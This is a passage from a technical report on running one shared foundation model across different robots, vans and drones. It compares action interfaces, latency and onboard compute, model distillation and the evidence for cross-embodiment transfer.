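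In training GR00T, Nvidia treats human video as data from another body, with latent actions in place of commands. After this joint training, it fine-tunes the model on data from one robot at a time, so the robots start from the same model but end up with separate checkpoints. Fine-tuning can also add sensor inputs. *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025), for example, uses GR00T as the base for a policy that takes in extra information such as contact.

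### One vector with a slot for everything

Separate action heads waste data when bodies have similar parts. Two robots may have nearly identical grippers, but data from one gripper does not train the output parameters for the other. A padded action vector avoids this by giving every quantity a fixed slot and putting zeros in the slots that a body does not use. RDT-1B, a policy for two-armed robots, uses 128 slots.

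*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar vector with 80 slots. Each of two arms has 29: seven for joint positions, nine for the position and orientation of the gripper, one for its opening, and twelve for finger joints. The remaining 22 are spare, for additions such as the speed of a mobile base. The state of a single Franka arm with a gripper fills 17 of the 80 slots.

A mask m marks the slots in use with 1 and the others with 0, and the loss ignores every slot with a 0:

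L = (1/B) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ (fᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ)² / Σⱼ mᵢⱼ ]

B is the number of samples in the batch, i indexes the samples, and j indexes the slots at each time step. The model's output is f, and v is the value it should have produced. Dividing by the number of active entries gives every sample the same influence, so a robot with dozens of joints doesn't outweigh one that takes two commands.

The output parameters for a slot receive gradients only from the bodies that use it. A vector for the pedestrian example would need six slots. The humanoid and the drone would both train the slots for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Only the drone would train vertical speed, and only the van would train acceleration and steering.

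Fixed slots help only if the numbers in them are comparable, and the Qwen team found that they often were not. Different datasets used different joint-angle conventions for the same model of robot. In one group of recordings from UR arms, 81% failed a check that compared the commands with the motion that followed, and the team threw them out. Adding a body this way requires very few extra parameters but can require a lot of data cleaning.

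Even accurate positions conflict if one dataset measures them from the robot's base and another from the camera. Qwen-RobotManip expresses the gripper's movement relative to a camera, so that a movement to the right in the picture produces similar numbers on every robot. This requires a calibrated camera in training and in use. Without one, the model uses coordinates measured from the robot's base.

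The approach works less well for machines that have little in common. A drone's rotor speeds might fit into the spare slots, but data from robot arms would not help train those slots, so the approach would lose most of its advantage over a separate head.

### Describing the body in words or numbers

*Qwen-VLA*, from the same team, puts each robot's values into the first columns of a shared array, so the columns no longer have fixed meanings. The first column might be a movement of the gripper on one robot and a joint angle on another. The text prompt resolves the ambiguity by giving the robot's name, its number of arms, the number of commands per second and the number of commands to predict. There are no separate heads, so training on any body updates the whole action network, which has about 1.15 billion parameters.

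This approach performed about as well as fine-tuning a separate model for each of two benchmarks. On the easier version of RoboTwin, one set of Qwen-VLA parameters scored 86.1%, compared with 86.0% for the best of the compared models fine-tuned only for that benchmark. On a benchmark with a simulated humanoid at a table, the scores were 56.7% and 58.3%. The models also differ in their training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the interface, but they do suggest that robot arms and the upper bodies of humanoids can be controlled without separate heads.

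The prompt includes the robot's name but not its mass, reach or top speed. The model has to associate these with the name during training, so a name that was not in the training data is of little use.

The prompt also leaves out the scale of the commands. Qwen-VLA converts each quantity to a number between −1 and 1, based on its 1st and 99th percentiles in each dataset, q₀₁ and q₉₉. Software has to reverse this before a command reaches the robot:

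a = q₀₁ + (ã + 1)(q₉₉ − q₀₁) / 2

Here ã is the model's output and a is the physical command. Suppose the percentiles for forward speed are −0.6 and 1.2 m/s in a humanoid's data and 0 and 14 m/s in a van's. An output of 0.5 then means 0.75 m/s for the humanoid and 10.5 m/s for the van. Loading the wrong percentiles would be dangerous, and inspecting the shared model would not reveal the mistake.

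A numerical description can include the physical facts that a prompt leaves out. In H-Zero, Lin and colleagues first convert every robot's joint angles into a common list:

q_common = M(s ⊙ (q_robot − b))

Subtracting b removes the differences between the robots' neutral poses, s reverses joints that turn the opposite way, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. M is a table of zeros and ones that assigns each joint its place. The team then describes each body with numbers such as each part's mass and each joint's maximum torque.

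Giving these numbers to the walking policy made it worse. Lin and colleagues trained policies in simulation on three humanoids, and I averaged their results over the 11 robots not used in training. Policies that received the numbers lasted for 25% of the test period, and policies without them lasted for 42%. The best result, 58%, came from giving the numbers only to the critic, a second network that scores the policy during training and is not used afterwards. The paper's own averages for the first two cases, 41% and 54%, are higher because they include the three training robots.

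This is probably because three bodies are too few. The descriptions of different robots formed separate clusters, so the policy could use them to identify each robot without learning how mass or torque affects walking. To add a new humanoid, engineers have to write M, s and b for it and then fine-tune the policy, which takes up to 30 minutes. Without fine-tuning, physical robots tended to jitter and drift.

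### Waypoints and skills

The shared model can also leave more of the work to each machine's own software. For navigation, Qwen-VLA outputs waypoints like NavFoM's but without the height, in the form (Δx, Δy, Δθ). A controller on the machine then works out how to reach them. Many vehicles and drones already have such a controller, so adding such a machine can take almost no extra work.

Waypoints contain no information about force or grip, so they suit navigation much better than manipulation. Some machines also can't follow some waypoints, such as one that is one metre to the left with no change of heading. The humanoid in the example can sidestep there in 2.5 seconds at its limit of 0.4 m/s, and the drone can slide across, but the van can't move sideways. If the van's wheelbase is three metres, its steering limit of 0.6 radians limits its turning radius to at least 3/tan(0.6), or about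 4.4 metres.

With skill calls, the shared model decides even less about the movement. Gao and colleagues describe language models that choose among skills a robot can already perform. The model might output "stop" or "pick up the cup", and code on the robot carries out the command. People can easily read, log and restrict these commands. But engineers have to supply every skill for each new body, and a robot can't do anything its skills don't cover.

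Skill calls also depend on accurate reports of what happened. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. If the skill reports success because the gripper is shut, the robot may start the washing step while the cup is still on the table.

| Interface | Input | Output | Cost of adding a body | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate head | Sensor data through the body's own adapter | Commands for that body | Small new networks and recordings to train them | Too little data for the new body |
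| Padded vector | Sensor data, with body readings in fixed slots | Values in the same slots | Converting and cleaning recordings | No suitable slot, or conflicting conventions |
| Text description | Images, instruction, body's name and command format | Values whose meaning depends on the text | A prompt, scaling values and usually recordings | Unfamiliar body, wrong prompt or wrong scaling |
| Numerical description | Joint readings and physical properties | Targets for a common list of joints | Mapping joints, measuring properties, fine-tuning | Too few bodies in training |
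| Waypoints | Images and instruction | Positions and headings | A controller that follows waypoints | Contact tasks and unreachable waypoints |
| Skill calls | Images, instruction and list of skills | A skill and its settings | Building every skill | Missing skills and false reports of success |

Developers can combine these interfaces. Qwen-RobotManip, for example, uses both a text prompt and its padded vector. For a van, a humanoid and a drone, the most sensible combination is probably waypoints for navigation and a separate head for the humanoid's arms and hands, because the three machines' commands share almost nothing except a path through space.

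### Why a head is more than a plug

Not every body can carry out every plan, so an action head cannot always convert the shared model's plan into commands without changing the plan.

Even robot arms differ in length and joint layout, so a base position that works for one robot can leave part of the same path out of another's reach. The Qwen team faced this problem when converting videos of human hands into training data for 15 two-armed robots. For each robot, software searched for a base position from which the arms could reach as many key points of the hand's path as possible.

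The same problem arises in the pedestrian example if the person steps into the path three metres ahead. The humanoid can easily stop in time. The drone needs a deceleration of 25/6, or about 4.2 m/s², which takes a tilt of about 23 degrees. The van needs 64/6, or about 10.7 m/s², but its limit is 8 m/s². If the van's action head cuts the command down to that limit, it will output −8 m/s², which is a valid command, and the van will hit the person at 4 metres per second.

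No action head can fix this at the last moment, because the van should have slowed down earlier, perhaps when a parked lorry blocked its view of the pavement. Whatever part of the system chooses the speed must therefore account for how well the van can brake, so this cannot be left to a head that only formats the final command.

The meaning of a command can also change while the robot stays the same. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, studied this on a WidowX robot arm. Leaving out damping and gravity, the low-level controller's rule for a joint is:

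torque = K(q_target − q)

q is the joint's current angle and K is the controller's stiffness. Suppose the target is 0.1 radians beyond the point where the arm touches a table. With K at 100 newton-metres per radian, the joint pushes with 10 newton-metres. With K at 20, the same command produces only 2, and the target would have to be 0.5 radians beyond the table to produce 10.

Converting commands in this way is not enough, because a different controller may require a different strategy. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of wiping a whiteboard. With soft controller settings, pressing into the board succeeded in 80 to 90% of trials, while carefully tracing its surface succeeded in only 15 to 25%. With stiff settings, tracing succeeded in 75 to 85%, while pressing produced too much force.

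The team recorded 2,880 demonstrations of four tasks, using six types of controller with four settings each. It then tested policies on types of controller left out of training. A policy trained on all the remaining data succeeded in 17.5% of trials. Adding copies of the demonstrations with mathematically converted commands lowered this to 15.0%. Success rose to 50.3% when the policy also received three recordings of the new controller's commands and the movements that followed.

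Another test used controllers that the policy had trained with, but only on other tasks. The policy succeeded in 12% of trials when it received the controller's type and settings, and in 27% when it received measurements of how the arm responds to commands. Example recordings from a different task raised success to 50%, and recordings of the same task raised it to 75%. As with H-Zero's body descriptions, giving the policy the right numbers helped little when it had not learned how to use them.

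Qwen-RobotManip also uses recorded behaviour to adapt to the body it is controlling, in its case from earlier in the same run. When the developers always supplied the most recent actions during training, the model learned to copy them and performed poorly at the tasks. They solved this by drawing the history from random points in the recording.

Yang and colleagues tested one model on one kind of arm. Their example recordings were expert demonstrations, which a developer may not have for a new machine. Even with these recordings, about half the trials with unfamiliar controllers failed. Large collections of robot data can hide this problem because each robot usually appears with one controller in one laboratory, so a policy can recognise the controller from the background.

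A firmware update that changes the stiffness of a fleet's joints could change how every robot behaves, even though the shared checkpoint is the same. Developers should test such an update as carefully as they would a new body.

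## Running a large shared model at the speed each machine needs

A correct command can fail if it arrives late. The shared model works from a camera image, and the machine and its surroundings keep moving while the model computes. How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on its body and speed, so a model fast enough for a delivery van may be far too slow to keep a humanoid upright.

A robot arm that takes 50 commands per second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), π0 needs 76 milliseconds to generate actions on a fast desktop graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Running the whole model for every command would therefore give about 13 commands per second. The total delay is longer still, and *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) breaks it down like this:

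delay = τ_sense + τ_pre + τ_infer + τ_plan + τ_comm + τ_act

The total delay is the sum of the times for sensing, data preparation, running the model, planning, communication and motor response. A faster chip doesn't shorten the last two.

A smaller part of a model can cause most of the delay. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot models, reports that the action expert in π0.5 does 8.8% of the estimated arithmetic but takes 57.2% of the time. This is probably because the action expert refines its output in several steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Even if the shared part took no time at all, the delay would fall by less than half.

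### What a delay of 100 milliseconds does

If a car takes 100 milliseconds to respond after its camera captures an image, it travels 3 metres in that time at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A drone with the same delay travels 1.5 metres at 15 metres per second. These figures assume constant speed and a stationary obstacle, and they exclude braking distance.

Whether 3 metres matter depends on the situation. The van in the pedestrian example needed 8 of its 12 metres to stop. At 8 metres per second, the remaining 4 metres allow a delay of half a second.

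Balance is less forgiving because a fall speeds up. The simplest model of a standing humanoid is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rigid, weightless rod that pivots at the ground. For a small tilt θ and a rod of length l:

θ″ = (g/l)θ

θ(t) = θ₀e^(t/T), where T = √(l/g)

Here θ″ is the tilt's acceleration, θ₀ is the tilt at the start and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². The second line is the solution for a body that is already falling. For a one-metre rod, T is about 0.32 seconds, so the tilt grows by a factor of e^(0.1/0.32), or about 37%, in 100 milliseconds. It grows by only 1.6% in 5 milliseconds but nearly quadruples in 440.

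If a body starts tilted but motionless, its tilt follows θ₀cosh(t/T) instead and grows by only 5% in the first 100 milliseconds. This model of falling also leaves out feet, ankles, the option of stepping and, most importantly, any correction during the delay. In a well-designed robot, a fast local controller corrects the fall, so the shared model does not have to.

### Slow plans, action chunks and fast control

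Developers therefore stack several loops running at different speeds. A slow layer interprets the instruction and plans the task, a middle layer produces action chunks, and a fast layer follows them and keeps the machine stable. A world model that searches through possible futures can usually run only in the slow layer. The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses the same division for its cars and its humanoid, IRON. XPENG (2026) describes a slow system for planning, a fast one for turning perception into actions and an "ultra-fast" one for the body, but gives no rates.

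The VLA in *RynnBrain 1.1* predicts a chunk of 32 steps. A loop that runs 30 times per second coordinates the timing of inference, the user interface and switches between sources of commands. A separate loop fills in the movements between the steps and sends the robot a command 200 times per second. The two loops exchange data through shared memory, so the faster one doesn't have to wait for the model.

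The 30 Hz figure is the rate of the coordinating loop. The model starts a new inference only every five steps. If each step lasts one cycle of the loop, a chunk covers about 1.1 seconds and the model starts about six inferences per second.

On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the VLA outputs hand commands and 64 numbers that encode the motion of the whole body. A separate whole-body controller, SONIC, then turns all of these into target positions for the joints.

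Switching from one chunk to the next can make the robot jerk, because the new chunk may begin with a different movement from the current one. RynnBrain 1.1 avoids this with real-time chunking, a method introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). While the robot carries out the old chunk, the model generates the new one and keeps its beginning close to the old plan.

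RynnBrain 1.1 does this by giving each step a weight. If inference takes three steps, for example, the first eight steps (five before the next inference and three during it) get a weight of 1, which holds them to the old plan. The weight then falls smoothly to 0, so the end of the chunk can respond to the new image. Black and colleagues report that a robot using real-time chunking could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

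Smooth movement can still rest on old information. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, calculate the average age, in steps, of the image behind each action:

average age = (H − 1)/2 + L

H is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk, and L is the inference delay in steps. If each step lasts 50 milliseconds, H = 5 and L = 2 (100 milliseconds), then the image is on average four steps, or 200 milliseconds, old when the robot acts on it. This is twice the inference delay, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves six metres in that time.

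Starting a new inference as soon as the last one finishes reduces the average age to (3L − 1)/2 steps, or 125 milliseconds. The model then has to run every 100 milliseconds. If the robot stopped to wait for each new chunk, the model would run only every 350 milliseconds.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect in simulation with objects moving at only 0.1 metres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Old images mainly hurt tasks that need precision, while pauses hurt tasks that need continuous motion. Neither effect would show up in most of the popular manipulation benchmarks, because their objects stay still and a slow model just takes longer to finish. High scores on them are weak evidence that a model can cope with traffic.

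Prediction can make up for part of the delay. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a small network that uses the old image features and the actions already under way to predict the image features and robot state when the new actions will start. This network is a small world model by this report's definition, and it is used to bring the policy's input up to date.

### Onboard or remote computing

A remote computer can be larger and faster than one on the robot, but the images and commands have to cross a network. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Offload or Overload*, using π0.5 to control a pair of robot arms that had to pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. They ran the task 20 times on each computer and timed DreamZero separately on recorded video.

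| Computer | Location | π0.5 inference time | π0.5 success | DreamZero inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin AGX, 32 GB | Onboard | About 440 ms | 30% | Does not fit in memory |
| Jetson Thor, 128 GB | Onboard | About 144 ms | 80% | 19.27 s |
| A100 | Cloud | About 60 ms | 80% | 6.22 s |

On the slowest computer, the arms ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, so they moved in jerks. The drop from 16 successes to 6 is too large to be chance. It happened even with real-time chunking, so that method does not make every delay harmless. Below about 150 milliseconds, extra speed made no visible difference on this task. DreamZero is too slow for direct control on any of the three machines, since each of its chunks covers only 1.6 seconds of movement.

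Network delay had a smaller and less certain effect. On a desktop-sized server, success fell from 80% to 70% when a variable delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way was added. In 20 runs that would be a difference of two successes, which could easily be chance. Bandwidth is a clearer obstacle. Lossless video, which keeps every detail, took about 100 megabits per second for the three cameras. Lossy compression, which discards some detail, cut this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second but reduced success.

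Sharing a remote computer also adds delay. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, the A100 took 158 milliseconds to answer four robots at once, about as long as a Thor takes to answer one. With more robots, requests start to queue. *Kairos* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses a nearby server by default and sends a request to the cloud only when the cloud's predicted response time, including network time, is shorter.

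If the connection fails, the machine has only the rest of its current chunk, perhaps a second of movement. A hovering drone can hold its position with its own sensors for a while. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop, so it has to keep steering and sensing the road long after the chunk runs out. A humanoid has to keep balancing even to stand still. *The Robot Data Factory* therefore puts motor control, reflexes and safety-critical inference on the robot itself.

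Onboard computing adds weight and uses power. The Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm that Pohland and colleagues also studied, has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses about 30 watts for its sensors and motors. It would run for six hours with a 6-watt computer that only relays data, but for 2.4 hours with an onboard computer that draws 60 watts (an illustrative figure).

For cars and humanoids, companies tend to publish computing capacity. XPENG's *AI Transforms the World* (2026) gives 3,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) for the GX, a car with up to four of the company's Turing chips. CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026) reports 750 TOPS per chip, so the three Turing chips in XPENG's humanoid, IRON, total 2,250 TOPS. These are peak figures, and readers can't use them to work out the model's response time or the computer's power use or weight.

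A brief search found no comparable measurements for a large shared model on a drone, but basic physics gives an idea of the cost. The ideal power needed to hover is:

P = (mg)^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

Here m is the drone's mass, ρ is the density of air and A is the area swept by the rotors. Suppose a one-kilogram drone can hover for 30 minutes at 150 watts. Adding a 200-gram computer raises the hovering power by 31%, to 197 watts. If the computer draws 40 watts, the total is 237 watts and the flight lasts 19 minutes. The same computer would hardly affect the range of an electric car, which uses many kilowatts at motorway speed.

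For drones, humanoid robots and vehicles, it is probably safest to handle balance, emergency stops and action chunks onboard and use a remote model only for slow planning. Gao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement. This division works only if the model that produces the action chunks fits on the machine.

### Making the model smaller

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A typical loss for a driving model is:

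L = (1 − λ) D(student, recorded action) + λ D(student, teacher)

D measures the difference between two outputs, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the teacher's output. A recording contains only the path the driver took, but the teacher can also supply the probabilities of other reasonable paths, so the student gets more information from each scene.

The student can have a different architecture from its teacher. *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) distils the reasoning of a driving model that contains a language model into a vision-only model. A teacher can also label training data. NVIDIA's vendor page *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) recommends using the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 to write explanations of driving scenes as training data for smaller models.

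Compression reduces the work a model has to do, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits or giving it fewer tokens. FastDriveVLA, a method XPENG developed with Peking University, keeps the tokens for important parts of the road scene and discards much of the background (XPENG, 2025). Cutting the tokens per input from 3,249 to 812 reduced computation by a factor of nearly 7.5. The saving exceeds the fourfold cut in tokens because a transformer compares tokens with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. XPENG says planning stayed accurate on a standard driving benchmark. However, the method could discard something important that looks like background, such as a child partly hidden by a hedge.

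Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that XPeng used both learned token compression and distillation to fit its second-generation VLA model onto weaker computers, as VLA Lite. CleanTechnica adds that XPeng changed the underlying architecture rather than just removing features. The company was already using distillation in 2025, when Yesky's *小鹏公布智驾最新进展*, a Chinese trade report, described a 72-billion-parameter model in the cloud and smaller models distilled from it in the cars.

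By late 2026 the second-generation VLA had at least three versions for cars:

| Version | Computer in the car | Planned release |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (Ultra and Ultra SE cars) | Several Turing chips | September 2026 |
| VLA Lite (Max cars) | One Turing chip | September 2026 |
| VLA Lite for older Max cars | Two Nvidia Orin-X chips | From December 2026 |

The release plan for the first two comes from Lei Tech, a Chinese trade site, and for the third from IT之家's *小鹏第二代 VLA Lite 蒸馏版 12 月开启双 Orin-X 车型首批推送，能力对齐单图灵 Max* (2026). In the IT之家 article, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, says that the company rewrote the whole architecture for the Orin-X cars and that this version matches the one for a single Turing chip. He made this claim before the Orin-X version was on the road. He also says that the rate at which drivers had to take over on small roads fell by 28% within two months of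 the single-chip version's release. This figure compares VLA Lite with its own earlier performance, so it doesn't show how close VLA Lite comes to the full model.

The model in XPeng's IRON robot may be less closely related to those in its cars. XPeng says its cars and robots share computing, data infrastructure, control and safety technology but have specialized capabilities for their own hardware and tasks. This does not establish that IRON runs the same checkpoint as any of the cars.

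### Testing each descendant

Machines that companies describe as sharing a model may therefore run different models derived from it. Distillation makes a student model resemble its teacher on average across the training scenes, so rare scenes have little influence. A student that makes one decision per second and agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time will still differ from it three or four times an hour. Most of these differences will be harmless, but an average score cannot show which ones are harmful.

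After fixing a fault in the teacher, engineers also have to retrain each student to pass on the fix. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports XPeng's claim that VLA Lite improves as the base model advances. Even if it does on average, engineers still have to check that a particular fix carried over to the new student and that this student can still do what the old one could.

The same checkpoint can need separate tests on different computers. In the tape experiment, π0.5 succeeded in 80% of runs on one onboard computer and 30% on another. Wen and colleagues found that the best of several VLAs at a given delay depended on the task and the target's speed, so a faster or slower chip could change which model is the better choice. *PhyAI* notes that developers also often use separate programs to run the same checkpoint in evaluation, in the cloud and on the robot, and offers a single program for all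 three.

Developers should therefore test each version on the computer and software it will use in operation, with realistic speeds and delays. For XPeng, that would mean repeating the full model's braking tests on one car with a single Turing chip and another with two Orin-X chips.

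## Does training on one kind of machine help another?

Testing every version of a model shows which machines it can control, but not whether sharing data helped. A drone policy trained partly on car recordings may fly well because of those recordings, despite them, or without learning anything from them. If the car recordings contribute nothing, much of the technical case for a shared model disappears, though one model may still be easier to maintain than two.

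### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that one model works for many robots may be claiming coverage, parity or transfer. Coverage means that one model can run several bodies. Parity means that it runs each body as well as a model built only for that body. Transfer means that data from one body improves performance on another.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Common substitute that falls short |
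|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One checkpoint on every body, against a trivial method such as moving straight ahead | Videos of copies fine-tuned for each robot |
| Parity | A specialist for each body, with the same architecture, data for that body and tuning effort | A higher score than another team's older model |
| Transfer | Two models with the same data for the target body, only one of which also trains on the other body | A gain after adding more data of any kind |

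Whether a shared model matches specialist models is largely independent of whether training on one machine helps another. A large network could store driving and flying as separate skills and match both specialists without any transfer between them. Transfer could also occur in a model that falls short of the specialists. For example, adding car data could double a drone's success rate from 20% to 40%, while a specialist trained on more flight data reaches 90%.

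A strict measure of transfer from body A to body B is:

transfer = S_B(D_B + D_A) − S_B(D_B + D_control)

S_B is the success rate on body B, and D_A and D_B are the recordings from the two bodies. D_control is unrelated material, such as ordinary web video, equal in amount to D_A. Both models should be the same size and train for the same number of steps, with the same share of steps spent on D_B. The sign of the result shows whether transfer is positive or negative.

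Most studies leave out the control and compare only D_B + D_A with D_B. That comparison is enough for a developer deciding whether to add car recordings they already own, but it doesn't show that the gain came from the other body.

Small effects also take many trials to detect. If two policies succeed about 80% of the time and truly differ by 6 percentage points, each policy needs about 360 runs for that difference to equal two standard errors, and few teams run that many on real robots.

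### Transfer among robot arms

Open X-Embodiment (2023), a collaboration among many robotics laboratories, made large tests of transfer possible by pooling more than 60 datasets. In its own experiments, training on other robots' data helped mainly robots with little data of their own. For robots with plenty of data, a small model trained on the whole collection did no better than one trained only on the target robot's recordings, but a much larger model did benefit from the pooled data.

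The collection is less varied than the number of datasets suggests. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) report in *OXE-AugE* that four robots supply more than 85% of the collection's real recordings. Most of the datasets also show only one robot in one setting, so a policy can learn to associate a robot with its background.

Ji and colleagues separate the two by editing the videos. Their software removes the robot from each frame, fills in the background and inserts a simulated robot of another type that follows the same gripper path. They did this with nine robots across 16 datasets and produced more than four million recordings.

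In simulation, the team converted 200 Franka arm demonstrations of each of five tasks to other arms. Policies trained on more of these arms did better on an arm left out of training. They also performed better on the original Franka when the lighting changed or the view was partly hidden. In physical tests, fine-tuning two existing policies, OpenVLA and π0, on the edited data raised success by 24 to 45% on unseen combinations of arm and gripper.

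This is good evidence that seeing many robots helps, because the task and scene stay the same while the robot changes. But the benefit probably comes from learning to ignore the robot's appearance. The inserted robots all follow the original gripper path and use similar grippers, so the edited videos don't show how a heavier arm moves or why it might need a different grasp.

### From wheels to grippers

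An object looks larger in a camera image as the camera approaches it, whether the camera is on a wheeled robot or an arm. Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) built a policy around this similarity in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*. They trained it on 18 datasets of manipulation, navigation and driving. The policy receives a picture of the desired result, such as a gripper holding a particular toy or the view at the end of a corridor, and outputs movements towards it.

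The team described every movement from the camera's point of view. The policy outputs seven numbers, three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A wheeled robot's movement of f forward and l to the left becomes:

(0, l, −f, 0, 0, 0, 0)

For the arm, a negative third number means moving down towards the table, the direction its wrist camera points. Driving forward and reaching down therefore both use the third number and change the camera image in a similar way.

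The policy succeeded in an average of 71% of trials across five manipulation tasks, which the paper reports as a 20% improvement over training on manipulation data alone. The gain was largest when the arm had to pick one of several unfamiliar objects from a cluttered table. Adding navigation data, but not the driving recordings, raised success on that task from 20% to 55%.

Yang and colleagues did not add an equal amount of unrelated video as a control, but two other experiments partly make up for this. In the first, recordings from offices and pavements helped the arm, while recordings from forest trails and off-road driving did not. The arm therefore did not benefit from just any extra video, although the datasets also differ in size. In the second, the team removed the goal picture and counted a grasp of any object as a success. The navigation data then raised success only from 40% to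 45%, which suggests that the arm had learned from the wheeled robots how to judge its position relative to a goal, rather than how to grasp.

In the other direction, manipulation data improved navigation by 5 to 7%, though the paper acknowledges that this could be variation between runs. The drone, a small quadcopter absent from the training data, succeeded in 95% of trials with or without the additional data. It had little room to improve, partly because the team had placed bright objects at the corners where it had to turn.

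The policy also controlled a two-armed mobile robot that it had not trained on. In half of its attempts, the robot drove to a table, picked up an egg and put it on a plate, using only one arm. Navigation generally carried over to new robots without new data. But manipulation policies usually fail on an arm and control scheme that were not in their training data, so the team had to record 400 demonstrations for the main manipulation tests.

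CrossFormer (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to about 900,000 recordings from 20 bodies, including arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and quadcopters, without aligning their movements by hand. In its main result, CrossFormer matched policies trained separately for each body, so one model can replace several without a loss in performance. Doshi, Walke and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet show significant positive transfer, although Ji and colleagues cite it among the studies in which training on several robots gave better transfer than training on one.

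### NavFoM, from indoor robots to cars

NavFoM, the navigation policy introduced earlier, comes closest to covering the range of machines in this report. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 8.02 million navigation samples, but cars and drones supply only a small part of them:

| Type of data | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Following written instructions indoors | 2.94 million | 37% |
| Web video with estimated camera paths | 2.03 million | 25% |
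| Searching for objects indoors | 1.02 million | 13% |
| Following a person | 0.90 million | 11% |
| Driving | 0.68 million | 8% |
| Drones following written instructions | 0.43 million | 5% |

NavFoM starts from Qwen2-7B, an existing language model. The team added 4.76 million questions and answers about images and video to the training data to help the network keep its general knowledge. Training took about 72 hours on 56 Nvidia H100 processors, or 4,032 processor-hours.

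NavFoM's markers for camera angle and time, mentioned earlier, are the sum of three parts:

marker = E_base + P_time(t) + P_angle(φ)

E_base identifies what follows as visual data. P_time and P_angle are small networks that encode the time t and the camera's angle φ. P_angle receives the angle as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree get similar values. On RxR, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows detailed directions through a building, NavFoM succeeded in 64.4% of runs with these markers, compared with 59.1% with a separately learned marker for each viewpoint and 52.3% with a more common way of encoding position.

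Several cameras soon produce more images than the model can process, so NavFoM keeps a frame from time t with probability:

P(t) = (1 − ε)e^(k(t − T)/T) + ε

T is the current time, ε is 0.1, and the software chooses k to stay within a fixed number of tokens. It always keeps the newest frame and is steadily less likely to keep older ones. This method had a 64.4% success rate, slightly better than the 62.4% from keeping frames at regular intervals.

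NavFoM outputs a path of eight waypoints. All machines share the small network that produces the path, but the software multiplies the result by a different scale for each kind of machine. A forward value of 1 means 1 metre for an indoor robot, 7.93 metres for a drone and 50.8 metres for a car. Because NavFoM is a policy, its results are not direct evidence about transfer in a world model.

Zhang and colleagues tested one version of NavFoM on seven public benchmarks without fine-tuning it for any of them. These are some of the results, with four cameras unless stated otherwise:

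| Test | Machine | NavFoM | Best compared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxR, one camera | Indoor robot | 57.4% | 51.8% |
| RxR | Indoor robot | 64.4% | 56.3% |
| Search for unfamiliar types of object | Indoor robot | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| Follow one person among several | Indoor robot | 62.0% | 57.6% |
| Reach unfamiliar targets outdoors | Drone | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Reach targets on unfamiliar maps | Drone | 6.3% | 4.2% |
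| NAVSIM driving score, eight cameras | Car | 84.3 | 88.1 |

NavFoM's indoor results are strong, particularly since many of the other models also use depth sensors or position measurements. On the drone benchmark, it beats the alternatives but still fails most of the time. Human pilots reached 94.5% in the part of that benchmark with familiar surroundings.

The driving result is respectable but below that of the best specialist, which also uses lidar. The best camera-only specialist in the comparison scored 84.6, and human drivers scored 94.8. A small network given only the car's own state and no images scored 65.6, so a good part of the score requires no understanding of the road.

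These figures show that NavFoM can work across different kinds of machine in simulation and on recorded driving data. It also seems to perform roughly as well as the specialist models, although those come from other projects and differ from NavFoM in their starting models and training data.

### How much NavFoM learned from other machines

Zhang and colleagues also compared NavFoM with versions trained on one task at a time. With data from all the other tasks, success at following a person rose from 12.6% to 62.0%, and success at searching for objects rose from 10.3% to 45.2%. These are the largest apparent gains from shared training among the studies here.

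Most of this improvement probably came from the other data teaching the model to use several cameras and recognise more objects, and had little to do with the other machines' bodies. Zhang and colleagues explain that the recordings for these two tasks came mainly from a single camera, while the tests used four. The search recordings also covered only a fixed set of objects. A model trained on one of these tasks alone was therefore poorly prepared for its test.

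TrackVLA, an existing model that specializes in following people, is a fairer comparison because it was trained on data from the same benchmark. With one camera, TrackVLA succeeded in 57.6% of runs and NavFoM in 61.4%. NavFoM's lead was about 4 percentage points, compared with 49 in the single-task experiment, and even the smaller lead could come from differences between the two models' architectures or starting points.

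The experiment also varied the tasks rather than the machines. Most of the data added to the person-following task came from other indoor robots and web video. To find out what the cars and drones contributed, the team would have to replace only the car and drone recordings with an equal amount of indoor data and retest the indoor robots.

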